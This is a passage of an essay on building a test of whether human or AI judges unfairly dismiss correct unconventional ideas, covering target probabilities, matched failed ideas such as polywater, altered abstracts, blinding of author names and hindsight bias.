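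Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg overlook this distinction in a thought experiment that the Vatican Observatory discusses. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on every text written by then. They expect it to call Galileo's view delusional because most of those texts place the Earth at the centre. Their assumption that a model can only repeat the most common opinion is out of date, though testers could check it on models trained only on old texts. But even if such a model rejected Galileo's view, its verdict alone would not show whether it had followed the majority or weighed the lack of observed parallax. Testers would also need its reasons and the probability it gave his view. The answer "delusional" would go well beyond the evidence, whereas "unlikely, because nobody has seen the stars shift" might not.

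### Estimating what the evidence supported

The target for an item should therefore be the probability that a well-informed judge would have given the claim at the item date. Fano and Macchia tried to estimate this probability for continental drift as of the 1930s. They started at 5 percent, because the idea was speculative and most geologists favoured a static Earth. For each of six lines of evidence, they then estimated how likely it was if drift was true and if it was false.

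| Evidence | Probability if drift is true | Probability if drift is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of past climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coasts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American data that fitted a rival model of the crust | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Bayes' theorem combines these by multiplication:

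odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × product of the ratios

The ratios multiply to 81. A starting probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, so the final odds are 81 to 19, a probability of 81 percent. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift in the 1930s was not rational, and that it was at least rational to pursue it.

The format is useful, but the number is much less certain than it looks. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the lines of evidence are nearly independent, but the first two overlap because geologists often inferred past climates from fossils. Counting them as a single line with a ratio of 9 lowers the result to 32 percent. The calculation also seems to give too much weight to missing evidence. Continents move only a few centimetres a year, which surveyors of the time could hardly have detected, so the lack of a measurement was weak evidence against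 drift. Leaving that line out raises the original result to 97 percent. Fano and Macchia also knew the outcome when they chose their numbers, which may have made the evidence look stronger to them.

### Splitting an idea into claims

Part of the difficulty is that "continental drift" is several claims. In Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy* (2012), the debate breaks up into smaller disputes over the fit of the coasts and the distribution of fossils and rocks, none of which anyone convincingly resolved at the time. A tester should split the idea before asking anyone to label it. Here is how the record for an item dated 1930 might look, with invented estimates from five historians:

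| Claim | True by present knowledge? | Historians' estimates for 1930 (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The continents were once joined and have moved far apart | Yes | 25, 40, 45, 60, 80 | 45 |
| Continents push their way through the ocean floor | No | 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 10 |
| Tides and the Earth's rotation drive the movement | No | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 |
| Currents in the rock below drive the movement | Partly | 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 | 20 |

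A judge who dismissed "Wegener's theory" because of the forces it proposed would be right about the third claim and might have said nothing about the first. Separating the claims lets the tester see which one the judge rejected. It also exposes careless estimates. No historian should give the last claim a higher probability than the first, because currents cannot drive a movement that never happened. The label "partly" means the last claim is still too broad, so the tester should narrow it or leave it out.

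On the first claim, a judge who says 45 percent matches the target, and one who says 3 percent is too dismissive. A judge who says 98 percent may be remembering what happened.

Ideas that turned out to be wrong also need a target probability based on the evidence available at the time. A physicist in 1880 had good reason to believe in the aether, so a judge who gives it a high probability at that date should not be penalized for poor reasoning.

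### When the historians disagree

The estimates for the first claim run from 25 to 80 percent. Before averaging them, the tester should find out why they differ. Historians may disagree about what people knew in 1930, for example whether Holmes's paper had reached American readers, and archives can often settle that. Or they may agree on the facts but weigh them differently, perhaps because one historian counts fossils and climate as separate evidence and another counts them as one piece. More archival work won't remove that disagreement, and pushing the historians towards a consensus would only hide it.

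A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Each historian works alone, lists the evidence for and against the claim with dates, and then gives a probability.
2. The historians compare lists and correct errors of fact, including any evidence that came after the item date.
3. Each gives a new probability, again alone.
4. The tester records the median as the target and keeps every estimate.
5. The tester faults a judge's reasoning only when the judge's probability falls outside the historians' range.

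When the range is very wide, the tester can learn little about reasoning from the item but can still use it to count false rejections. The tester should set the cutoff for "very wide" before seeing any judge's answers.

Trying the labelling on a few items first would be wise, because Mao (2026) found in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* that even careful people may not agree on such labels. Mao's protocol gives an AI system the papers available before a cutoff date, has it write research questions, and uses later papers to see what became of them. One label records whether researchers answered the question, and another records what happened to its premise, such as whether it was supported, weakened or refuted. For example, one question asked whether the very low amount of water that a 2017 paper reported in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artefact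 of the analysis. Three later analyses found ordinary amounts of water, so the question was answered and its premise refuted. A single label for success or failure could not record both outcomes. The premise label is close to a truth label, but Mao has no label for whether the premise was reasonable to believe at the cutoff.

Two human annotators labelled 90 of these questions and agreed on only 41 to 44 percent of labels, compared with about 30 percent expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two recent AI models agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60, but each scored only 0.21 against the professional annotators. A tester who used several AI models as historians could therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy. Mao recommends using fewer labels and conditions that people can check, and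 testing human agreement before relying on the labels. Historians might do better than Mao's annotators, one of whom was not an expert and both of whom read only abstracts, but they would also be answering a harder question.

### Philosophy and ethics

Even in science, wide acceptance doesn't reliably show that an idea is true. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, cites a survey in which 22 percent of American geologists had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 percent by 1977. The recent converts knew the new research no better than the remaining opponents did. Pellegrini argues that the change depended heavily on the wider culture and on who held university posts. Weber and Šešelja have defended the view that evidence explains the change, and Pellegrini has replied. A tester also can't wait for a consensus that formed in an ideal way, because according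 to *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met one philosopher's standard for a proper scientific consensus.

The tester does not need to settle this dispute for continental drift, because satellites now measure the continents moving. Philosophers rarely have comparable measurements, so an idea's later acceptance may be the only evidence that it was right.

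The most certain labels come from mathematics that borders on philosophy. In the late 19th century Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, can contain every real number. For any list of infinite decimals, one can write a new decimal using only 4s and 5s, so that its first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, its second digit from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list. Leopold Kronecker, a leading mathematician in Berlin, opposed Cantor's work, but anybody can check this proof. The claim that completed infinite collections really exist is separate, and some philosophers and mathematicians still reject it.

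Non-Euclidean geometry can also be split into separate claims, one mathematical and one physical. In 1829 Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry in which many lines through a point never meet a given line, whereas Euclid allows only one. Eugenio Beltrami proved in 1868 that this geometry contains no contradiction unless Euclid's does. Physicists have to test by experiment whether physical space obeys Euclid's rules, and they have found that gravity makes space depart from them.

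Gottlob Frege's logic is a less clear case of a correct idea. In 1879 he published a notation for "every" and "some" that captures inferences traditional logic could not, such as the step from "every horse is an animal" to "every horse's head is an animal's head". Early reviewers saw little value in it, but logicians now widely use notations descended from it. We can check that the notation handles such inferences, but whether it is the right account of reasoning is partly a matter of judgement. Frege also claimed that arithmetic is just logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the system he had built to prove this contradicted itself. A tester who labelled "Frege's logic" as vindicated would be counting that contradictory system as correct too.

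Jeremy Bentham's defence of homosexuality has the weakest label, even if we are confident that he was right. In an essay written in about 1785, he argued that the law had no good reason to punish sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. Many people now agree, but many others do not, and no proof or experiment could settle the moral question. Some of his supporting claims are easier to check, such as his denial that homosexuality threatened the population. His view was unconventional, but he left the essay unpublished, so there is no record of experts considering and rejecting his argument.

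One objection to using moral cases such as Bentham's is that they measure agreement with present opinion. An AI model that has absorbed modern attitudes would approve of Bentham's conclusion without weighing his argument. If present opinion is wrong on some other moral question, a judge that recognised the error would lose marks under the answer key.

The builder could answer the objection by using only cases that proof or experiment has settled. But this would exclude most of philosophy, including the conceptual work for which the test would be most useful. Skill at judging Cantor's proof may not carry over to judging an argument about what makes an AI system an agent.

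The builder could instead keep the cases with less certain labels and report separate results for ideas that rest on proof, experiment, stable agreement among experts, and current moral opinion. Suppose a judge accepts 50 percent of the vindicated ideas settled by proof or experiment and 95 percent of those that match current moral opinion. This gap, which a single average would hide, would suggest that the judge recognises approved conclusions more readily than good arguments, although the moral cases could also be easier. Reporting the groups separately seems the better choice, provided that nobody presents the results for moral cases as a measure of accuracy.

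### Citations and awards as substitutes

Labels based on citations take much less work to produce, because a program can generate them without historians. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and labelled the paper with significantly more citations as the better one. Their best model, trained on these pairs, picked the more cited paper 82.7 percent of the time on a test set. They appeal to David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. That may work for taste, but qualified judges can be wrong about facts, as the geologists who rejected continental drift were.

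Training on citations also made the model better at predicting which papers got more attention online and which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review score. Its accuracy on review scores rose from 76.8 to 88.5 percent. Citations and review scores therefore seem to reflect some of the same qualities. This makes citations a poor check on reviewers, because other researchers may also ignore an idea that reviewers wrongly dismiss. Researchers may also cite a paper to refute it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can miss papers recognised late.

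Slow acceptance is a bigger problem when ideas are labelled soon after publication. *Proof of Time* uses citation counts from November 2025 for conference papers published earlier that year, whereas continental drift took about half a century to be accepted. The paper calls such signals imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea and warns that they may miss important work that gains influence slowly or outside mainstream venues.

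*Proof of Time* also tests whether models can predict which award tier a paper reached, from "Findings" (a lesser form of acceptance) to best paper. Every paper in that task had already been accepted, so the task can't show whether a judge would have wrongly rejected any of them.

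## Choosing wrong ideas to set beside them

The wrong ideas in the test affect a judge's score as much as the vindicated ones do. Suppose the tester puts the insect theory of the dying apple trees next to a claim that somebody has cursed the orchards. A judge could get both right by approving whatever sounds like science. On a journal or grant panel, though, wrong ideas usually sound like science too, and the same judge may dismiss every unfamiliar claim to be safe, which a test with crude wrong ideas would not reveal.

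A wrong idea can also have too much evidence behind it. If chemical analyses from six laboratories support the theory of poisoned river water and only a hunch supports the insect theory, a judge who weighs evidence well will favour the wrong theory, and the score will look like a bias against correct new ideas.

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to pick out the earlier papers that had inspired a piece of research from about 75 candidates. To avoid making the wrong candidates too easy to rule out, it drew them in equal numbers from closely related papers, the same discipline and unrelated disciplines. The models tended to choose papers close to the research, so if all the wrong candidates had come from unrelated disciplines, the scores would have been high but meant little.

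### Failures that serious scientists defended

Ideas that actually failed are the most natural ones to set beside vindicated ideas, because scientists found them convincing. In 1903 the French physicist Prosper-René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and other physicists at first reported confirming it. Physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron within the previous eight years, so another kind of ray seemed plausible. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported cold fusion, a nuclear reaction in a simple apparatus at about room temperature. Bauer, in *Science or Pseudoscience*, points out that respected scientists for a time took quite seriously both cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water.

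Polywater began in the early 1960s, when Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in a hair-thin glass tube and found that the liquid at the bottom was denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed a well-known institute in Moscow, took up the work and reported that the liquid hardened at about −40 °C and boiled far above 100 °C. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), his talk in England in 1966 drew only a few polite questions. But one listener, Brian Pethica of Unilever, had his laboratory repeat the work, and three years later the laboratory confirmed the odd properties.

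The strongest evidence for polywater came in June 1969 from Ellis Lippincott, an American expert in spectroscopy, which identifies substances by the light they absorb or scatter. Polywater's infrared spectrum matched none of the roughly 100,000 in a database (Slate, 2013). *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O*, a news report that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) published that September, adds that chemical tests had found no significant silicon and only traces of sodium. Lippincott's group proposed that the water molecules had joined into sheets of hexagons or branching chains, with bonds at least 15 times as strong as those between ordinary water molecules, and pointed to known compounds with similar spectra. The eminent British scientist J. D. Bernal told Deryagin that this was "the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century".

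Polywater also drew good objections at the time. AIP's report quotes a chemical physicist who suspected that silicates had dissolved out of the tubes and escaped detection. Two other groups noticed that nobody had used the same tube for more than one sample, which suggested that the glass was releasing something into the water. Other critics argued that if polywater was the more stable form, any ordinary water that touched it should turn into polywater.

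The critics were right about contamination. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992), Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Labs, describes finding samples that were up to 60 percent sodium. When he made polywater from heavy water, the spectrum stayed the same, although the heavier hydrogen atoms should have changed it. He then found that sweat wrung from his T-shirt after handball had a spectrum strikingly similar to polywater's. Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing reported in *The spectra of polywater* (1971) that the substance did not form in thoroughly steamed apparatus. Deryagin gave up the idea in 1973.

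The difficulty of a polywater item therefore depends heavily on its date.

| Item date | For polywater | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Soviet measurements of density, freezing and boiling | Tiny samples, and ordinary water ought to turn into it |
| September 1969 | British confirmation, a unique spectrum, chemical tests that found few impurities | Each tube used only once, silicates hard to detect |
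| April 1970 | Deryagin stands by his own samples | Lippincott has trouble repeating his results, Bell Labs finds heavy contamination |
| January 1971 | Very little | Sweat has a similar spectrum |

An item from 1971 would be too easy. The 1969 item is much harder, but the tester still has to decide what counts as available evidence. Years earlier, Deryagin had given 25 samples to a colleague, V. L. Talrose, who found large amounts of organic contamination. Rousseau says this analysis appeared in an obscure journal, so few American chemists could have known of it. A judge who read about it would have a much easier time than they did.

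Rousseau calls polywater, cold fusion and a claim about extremely diluted solutions "pathological science", and gives three signs of it: the effect is barely detectable, its supporters readily disregard accepted theory, and they avoid the experiment that could prove them wrong. A tester shouldn't use these signs to choose wrong ideas. Many vindicated ideas also began with faint effects or contradicted accepted theory, as Howard Temin's did. If every wrong idea in the test showed the signs and few of the right ones did, a judge could do well just by looking for the signs.

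The greater difficulty is finding enough failures, since most well-read judges will recognise the famous ones. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of failed information epidemics in the scientific journal literature*, looked for publication patterns that mark a failed wave of research. Four were distinctive of polywater and cold fusion: an influential founding paper, a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, a similar change in the number of articles, and contributions from several disciplines. A search for these patterns might turn up forgotten cases. But two examples are weak support for a search method, and it would find only ideas that attracted many researchers, whereas many vindicated ideas had few early supporters.

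Clinical trials offer far more failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes to take 200 to 500 completed trials, show language models only what was known at the start, and compare the models' estimates of success with the outcomes. Each trial has a start date and a recorded result, and the successes and failures come from the same source. But a typical drug trial does not contradict expert opinion, so most trials would serve better as conventional items.

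The best wrong ideas to use may be those that specialists identify while searching old submissions for forgotten correct ideas, because the wrong and correct ideas would then come from the same field and period. Proposals that reviewers only scored low, such as those in *SoundnessBench*, would be unsuitable because nobody has shown that they were wrong.

### Correct ideas with the result changed

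A tester who can't find a suitable failure can make one by altering a correct idea. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, did this for BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Each altered abstract keeps the original background and methods but changes the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered abstracts, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote another 100. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the real one.

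The researchers did not ask the models for an answer in words. They calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, ..., x<sub>i−1</sub>) )

Here t is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the abstract, and p is the probability that the model gives to token x<sub>i</sub> after reading the ones before it. The model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity. On the 200 pairs that people wrote, 15 models averaged 81.4 percent and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 percent, while guessing would average 50 percent. When the researchers kept only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each pair, the human score rose to 66.2 percent.

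Those models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are long out of date, but the rules for altering an abstract are still useful. The altered version had to be false but coherent, so an editor who changed "decreases" to "increases" also had to change any later sentence that mentioned the decrease. Editors also had to avoid changes that might be true. If an abstract reports activity in the hippocampus, replacing it with the striatum, another brain region, might not make the abstract false, because the striatum may have been active as well. GPT-4 often broke the rules by contradicting the abstract's conclusion or by editing the opening sentence, which usually states general knowledge.

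Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models could identify the altered abstracts from the edits alone. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences that differed, so the models must have been using the rest of the abstract. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) gives some reason for caution, because models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. This shows that a model can score highly without reading the argument anything like a human would. It doesn't show that the edits left traces, because a model trained on backwards text can still learn which findings go with which methods.

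Later work has reused BrainBench and tried harder formats. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combined people's and models' judgments on the 100 pairs that GPT-4 wrote. The models' lead over people was smaller on these pairs but still clear. *SciPredict* (2026) has 405 tasks about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right about 20 percent of the time, regardless of their confidence. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they judged least predictable to about 80 percent on those they judged most predictable. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, builds questions from abstracts and discards any that misstate the abstract or are too vague to check. A tester who alters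 historical ideas could apply the same filter.

None of these tests measures resistance to correct new ideas, and altering ideas the way BrainBench does would not be enough to do so. Reversing the claim that the continents have moved gives what most geologists believed in 1930, so a judge who prefers the altered version may simply be following the majority. BrainBench could come closer to measuring resistance if somebody reported separate scores for the pairs where most neuroscientists chose the false version, since those real results were presumably surprising. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts it will fail, when the study could have led to a breakthrough.

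If the tester changes only an idea's conclusion, it no longer follows from the evidence, and a judge can notice this without knowing anything about the subject. If the tester also changes the evidence, the judge reads about results that nobody obtained, and believing them is not a mistake in reasoning. Altering an idea works best where the real evidence leaves a detail open. An altered orchard item, for example, could keep all the evidence but blame spores carried on the wind, which the netting might also have kept out. Like the original theory, the altered one contradicts the botanists who blame frost, but it is wrong.

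### Ideas from outsiders

Websites and forums hold a huge number of recent unconventional ideas, most of them probably wrong. *PseudoBench* (2026) collects 200 pseudoscientific claims, including one for a perpetual motion machine, each with its supposed evidence. Its builders began with 8,484 entries from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for amateur theories, then removed vague and repeated ones, leaving 1,271. They had a Claude model score these for absurdity and drew the 200 from the most absurd. They wanted claims that are "not even wrong", meaning claims that cannot be tested or that violate well-established principles. They left out frontier hypotheses and live controversies so that the benchmark would not reward systems for suppressing scientific exploration.

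The builders asked seven AI research systems to investigate each claim and write a paper supporting it. A grading model scored each paper on how polished, persuasive and faithful to the claim it was, and the "resistance" score was 100 minus the average. A higher resistance score is better here, and it does not measure resistance to correct new ideas. Resistance scores ranged from 15.4 to 27.4 percent, and no system openly refused more than 4 percent of the tasks.

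Those low scores do not show that the systems believed the claims, because the systems were instructed to argue in favour. With neutral instructions, the share of papers in which OpenAI's Codex rejected or corrected the claim rose from 7 to 48.5 percent. It still supported the claim in the other 51.5 percent, which is worrying. But a system that refused every unconventional claim would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject every vindicated idea. *PseudoBench* can't detect that fault because it contains no correct unconventional ideas.

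Its claims are also too crude to serve as matched wrong ideas. The builders give "light is God's ruse" as an example of a claim that is not even wrong, and nobody would confuse it with Lippincott's account of polywater. One result does help in choosing better ones, because the systems weakened or dropped claims about mysticism and mathematics more often than claims about physics, engineering and the Earth. The builders suggest that claims in the last three fields come with familiar formulas and models but are hard to refute on the spot. The wrong ideas in a test of judgment should share these features.

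Rejected forum posts are closer to the borderline. In an informal trial on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, a contributor picked three posts that the forum had rejected and asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for critical assessments. The models rated one post low on validity and found its mathematics flawed, and they described another as more like amateur philosophy of mind than science. The third post, a plan for building general AI out of existing techniques, got better assessments. GPT-5 called it a measured plan, while Claude wrote that the parts were valid but that there was no reason to expect them to add up to general intelligence. The contributor thought these verdicts fairly reasonable and was glad that the models had not fully rejected the third post, which was hard to evaluate.

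The trial used only three posts and included no correct ideas for comparison. A judge that was harsh on every amateur would have given much the same verdicts on two of the three. We also can't be certain that the rejected posts were wrong, since moderators sometimes reject posts for being unclear. Current material is therefore hard to label, because the claims we can safely call wrong are mostly crude. A tester could include a few crude claims to check that the judge is paying attention, but should leave them out of the main scores.

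### Matching the two groups

For most of the test, then, the tester needs real failures, with altered ideas to fill the gaps. A practical way to match them to the vindicated ideas is as follows:

1. For each vindicated idea, look for a failure from the same field and decade.
2. Choose the two item dates so that the ideas had similar amounts and kinds of evidence, such as measurements from a single laboratory.
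3. Ask historians what share of experts rejected each idea at its date, and keep only pairs with similar shares.
4. Write both items to the same length and plan, with the same number of objections.
5. Give all the items to raters who don't know which ideas succeeded, with the claims and results blanked out, and ask them to guess from the style and topic alone.
6. Rewrite or replace items until the raters do no better than chance.

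*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) offers a reasonable standard for matching length. It used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that oversold their results, each paired with a neutral version that researchers had kept within 25 words of the original. With 40 ideas of each kind, a rater who guesses will score between about 39 and 61 percent 19 times out of 20. One rater scoring 58 percent is therefore not a concern, but five raters all scoring 58 percent probably is, especially if they make the same guesses.

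Step 2 matters most, as polywater and the strange behaviour of helium-3 show. The two cases are three years apart. Both claims were that a simple substance can enter an unexpected state, and critics of both argued that this could not happen. But groups in three countries had reported evidence for polywater by September 1969, while the evidence for the helium-3 claim in 1972 came from one laboratory.

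A hypothetical judge ignores expert opinion, gives every claim a starting probability of 20 percent, and accepts a claim if the evidence raises that probability above 50 percent. The likelihood ratios below are invented. Each is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Item | Ratio | Final probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium-3, 1972 (right) | 3 | 43% | Dismiss |
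| Polywater, September 1969 (wrong) | 8 | 67% | Accept |
| Polywater, 1966 (wrong) | 3 | 43% | Dismiss |

If a tester pairs helium-3 with polywater as of 1969, the judge accepts the false novel idea and dismisses the true one. If the tester instead uses polywater as of 1966, when the evidence came only from Deryagin's circle, the same judge dismisses both, which shows that the judge is merely strict. A mismatch in ratios between the vindicated ideas and the correct conventional ones would distort the resistance score directly. If every correct conventional idea had a ratio of 8 and every vindicated idea had a ratio of 3, this judge would accept all the conventional ideas and dismiss all the vindicated ones. The judge would then score 100 points of resistance without considering whether any idea was conventional.

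A tester can also match the ideas too closely. If the evidence at the item date supported a right idea and its wrong partner equally, even a perfect judge could not tell them apart, and every judge's sensitivity would be near zero. The tester should therefore match the features a reader notices at a glance, and roughly match the amount of evidence, but keep the details that help a careful reader tell the ideas apart. In the polywater item, one such detail is that nobody had used a tube twice. Specialists who read the full items should do somewhat better than chance, but raters who see only style and topic should not.

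### Conventional ideas, right and overturned

The test needs correct conventional ideas because resistance is measured by comparing how a judge treats them with how it treats correct unconventional ones. It also needs conventional ideas that were later overturned, because without them a judge who always sides with the majority of experts can look modestly skilled. Such a judge accepts every correct conventional idea, rejects every matched wrong idea and rejects every vindicated idea. With equal numbers of each, it is right 67 percent of the time. If the tester adds the same number of overturned ideas, the judge accepts all of those too, and its accuracy drops to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

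Scientific disputes can supply items in pairs, since each has a conventional side.

| Dispute | Unconventional claim | Conventional claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matching fossils on separate continents, 1930s | The continents have moved apart (right) | Land that later sank once joined the continents (wrong) |
| The liquid in thin tubes, 1969 | It is a new form of water (wrong) | It is ordinary water with impurities (right) |

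Both sides of a dispute share a topic and a date, so they are easy to match. But a judge who sees both will know that at least one is wrong, so the tester should give them to different people, or to an AI model in separate sessions.

Overturned ideas need as much care as vindicated ones. Experts seldom argue at length for what everybody believes, so the tester may have to assemble the case from textbooks and replies to critics. A textbook's confident tone would make the conventional items easy to spot, so the raters should check for this too. The target probability again depends on the item's date. By 1904 several careful experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, so an aether item from that year needs a much lower target probability than one from 1880.

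## Rewriting the ideas so that names and outcomes do not show

Giving judges the original papers would be the simplest test, but a judge could score well by reading only the authors' names. A paper on a vindicated idea may carry the name of a later Nobel laureate, and a paper on cold fusion would carry the names of Fleischmann and Pons.

Names also affect reviewers when nobody yet knows how an idea will turn out. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not explain any difference in the reviews. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. The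 cleanest comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author and who then received a manuscript naming Smith, Inoua or nobody as author.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions. They seem to have thought the paper itself was better.

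This was a single paper in a single field, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case. Still, the gap between Smith's version and the anonymous one is 26 percentage points. The resistant judge in the earlier invented example had a resistance score of 40 points. If only the vindicated ideas carried famous names, an effect of this size could hide well over half of that score.

AI reviewers respond to names too, though *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in the one model it examined. The study gave GPT-4o mini ten recent papers from a leading journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and varied only the author. The author had one of 40 invented names and worked at Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. The model acted as both editor and reviewer and gave 402,500 responses.

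When the model acted as a reviewer, it rejected papers 6.7 percent of the time on average. Showing it an author lowered that rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter, while a less prestigious university raised it by 0.5 points, which was barely statistically significant. When the model acted as an editor, less prestigious universities lowered its quality scores by about 1 percent. This effect looks smaller but was more reliable, since it appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline work, but few of the ten papers were borderline because all had already passed peer review.

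Naming an author helped more than a modest university hurt, so hiding the author seems to have made this model harsher on everybody. The tester should therefore remove the names from every item, including the conventional ones. The extra harshness should then largely cancel out when the tester subtracts one rejection rate from the other.

### Hindsight in the people who build the test

A tester can easily delete a name from an item but will find it much harder to keep out hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was.

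*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some students, the account ended with a sentence, usually false, saying which outcome had occurred. In all 24 comparisons, students told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than students told no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the average probability of a British victory was 34 percent among students told no outcome and 57 percent among those told that the British had won.

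Fischhoff then told other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The average gap was still 9.2 points, so a tester who tries to ignore an idea's outcome will probably fail.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The exact size of the bias is therefore uncertain.

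In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found a similar bias in judgements of scientific results, which are closer to what a tester works with. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. Everyone read how an experiment worked. People who were also told its result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to replicate, than people who considered the same result only as a possibility. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 people and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

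Hindsight can distort the test before the rewriting starts, because it affects which ideas the tester picks. A tester may pick the helium-3 result as a clear case of resistance because, looking back, the result seems obviously sound and its referee foolish. An idea that was accepted only after a long and confusing dispute makes a less satisfying story, but it may be closer to what judges face.

Hindsight probably does the most damage when someone rewrites the ideas. Fischhoff asked his students to rate the relevance of each fact in the war account on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read no ending rated it 4.28, those who read that the British won rated it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. A writer shortening the account would probably keep that sentence if they knew the British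 had won, and might well cut it if they knew the British had lost.

The writer of an item on continental drift has the same problem. Anyone who has heard of plate tectonics will want to give Arthur Holmes's convection currents a full paragraph and skip the forces Wegener proposed, because the later theory did not use them. That item would make a better case for drift than any geologist read in 1930. A writer describing polywater will want to open with the fact that nobody used a tube twice. Both changes make it easier to tell correct ideas from incorrect ones, so judges will look more skilled than they are. According to *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on how people communicate hindsight bias, the distortion in a written account reflects its author's bias, and reading the account can also increase the reader's.

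If the people labelling the ideas know the outcomes, hindsight can instead make a judge look too dismissive. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had occurred multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.96 on average. Suppose a historian who did not know the outcome would give continental drift a 45 percent chance on the evidence available in 1930. If knowing the outcome had the same effect on the historian, odds of 45 to 55 would become about 88 to 55, or 62 percent. A judge who correctly said 45 percent would then seem to underrate the idea.

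Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976), people saw general-knowledge questions with the answers marked and estimated how well they would have done without seeing the answers. They overestimated, and neither urging them to take care nor explaining the bias to them had any appreciable effect. Fischhoff suggested that people ask themselves whether they would have believed the opposite answer, but had not yet tested this advice.

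In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have produced the opposite one. This reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. Munnich and colleagues later had 112 online workers and 166 psychology students explain an alternative result for each of four studies, and found little hindsight bias. They think the explaining may have removed it, but every participant had to explain, so there was no comparison group.

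A tester should ask for two alternatives, because asking for too many can backfire. In a 2002 experiment that Munnich and colleagues describe, people who gave two thoughts about a different ending to the Gurkha war found that ending more likely, while people who had to give ten found it less likely. Presumably the second group struggled to reach ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was far-fetched.

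### A procedure for writing the items

Since nobody can reliably set an outcome aside, the best remedy is to give the writing to people who never knew it. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. An editor who knows the case collects the original paper, any surviving referees' reports and any replies from critics before the item date. Nobel lectures, textbooks and later histories stay out of the file.
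2. The editor deletes names, institutions, journals and the dates of individual experiments, and replaces terms that came into use later with plain descriptions. The item date stays, because the judge needs to know which period the evidence comes from.
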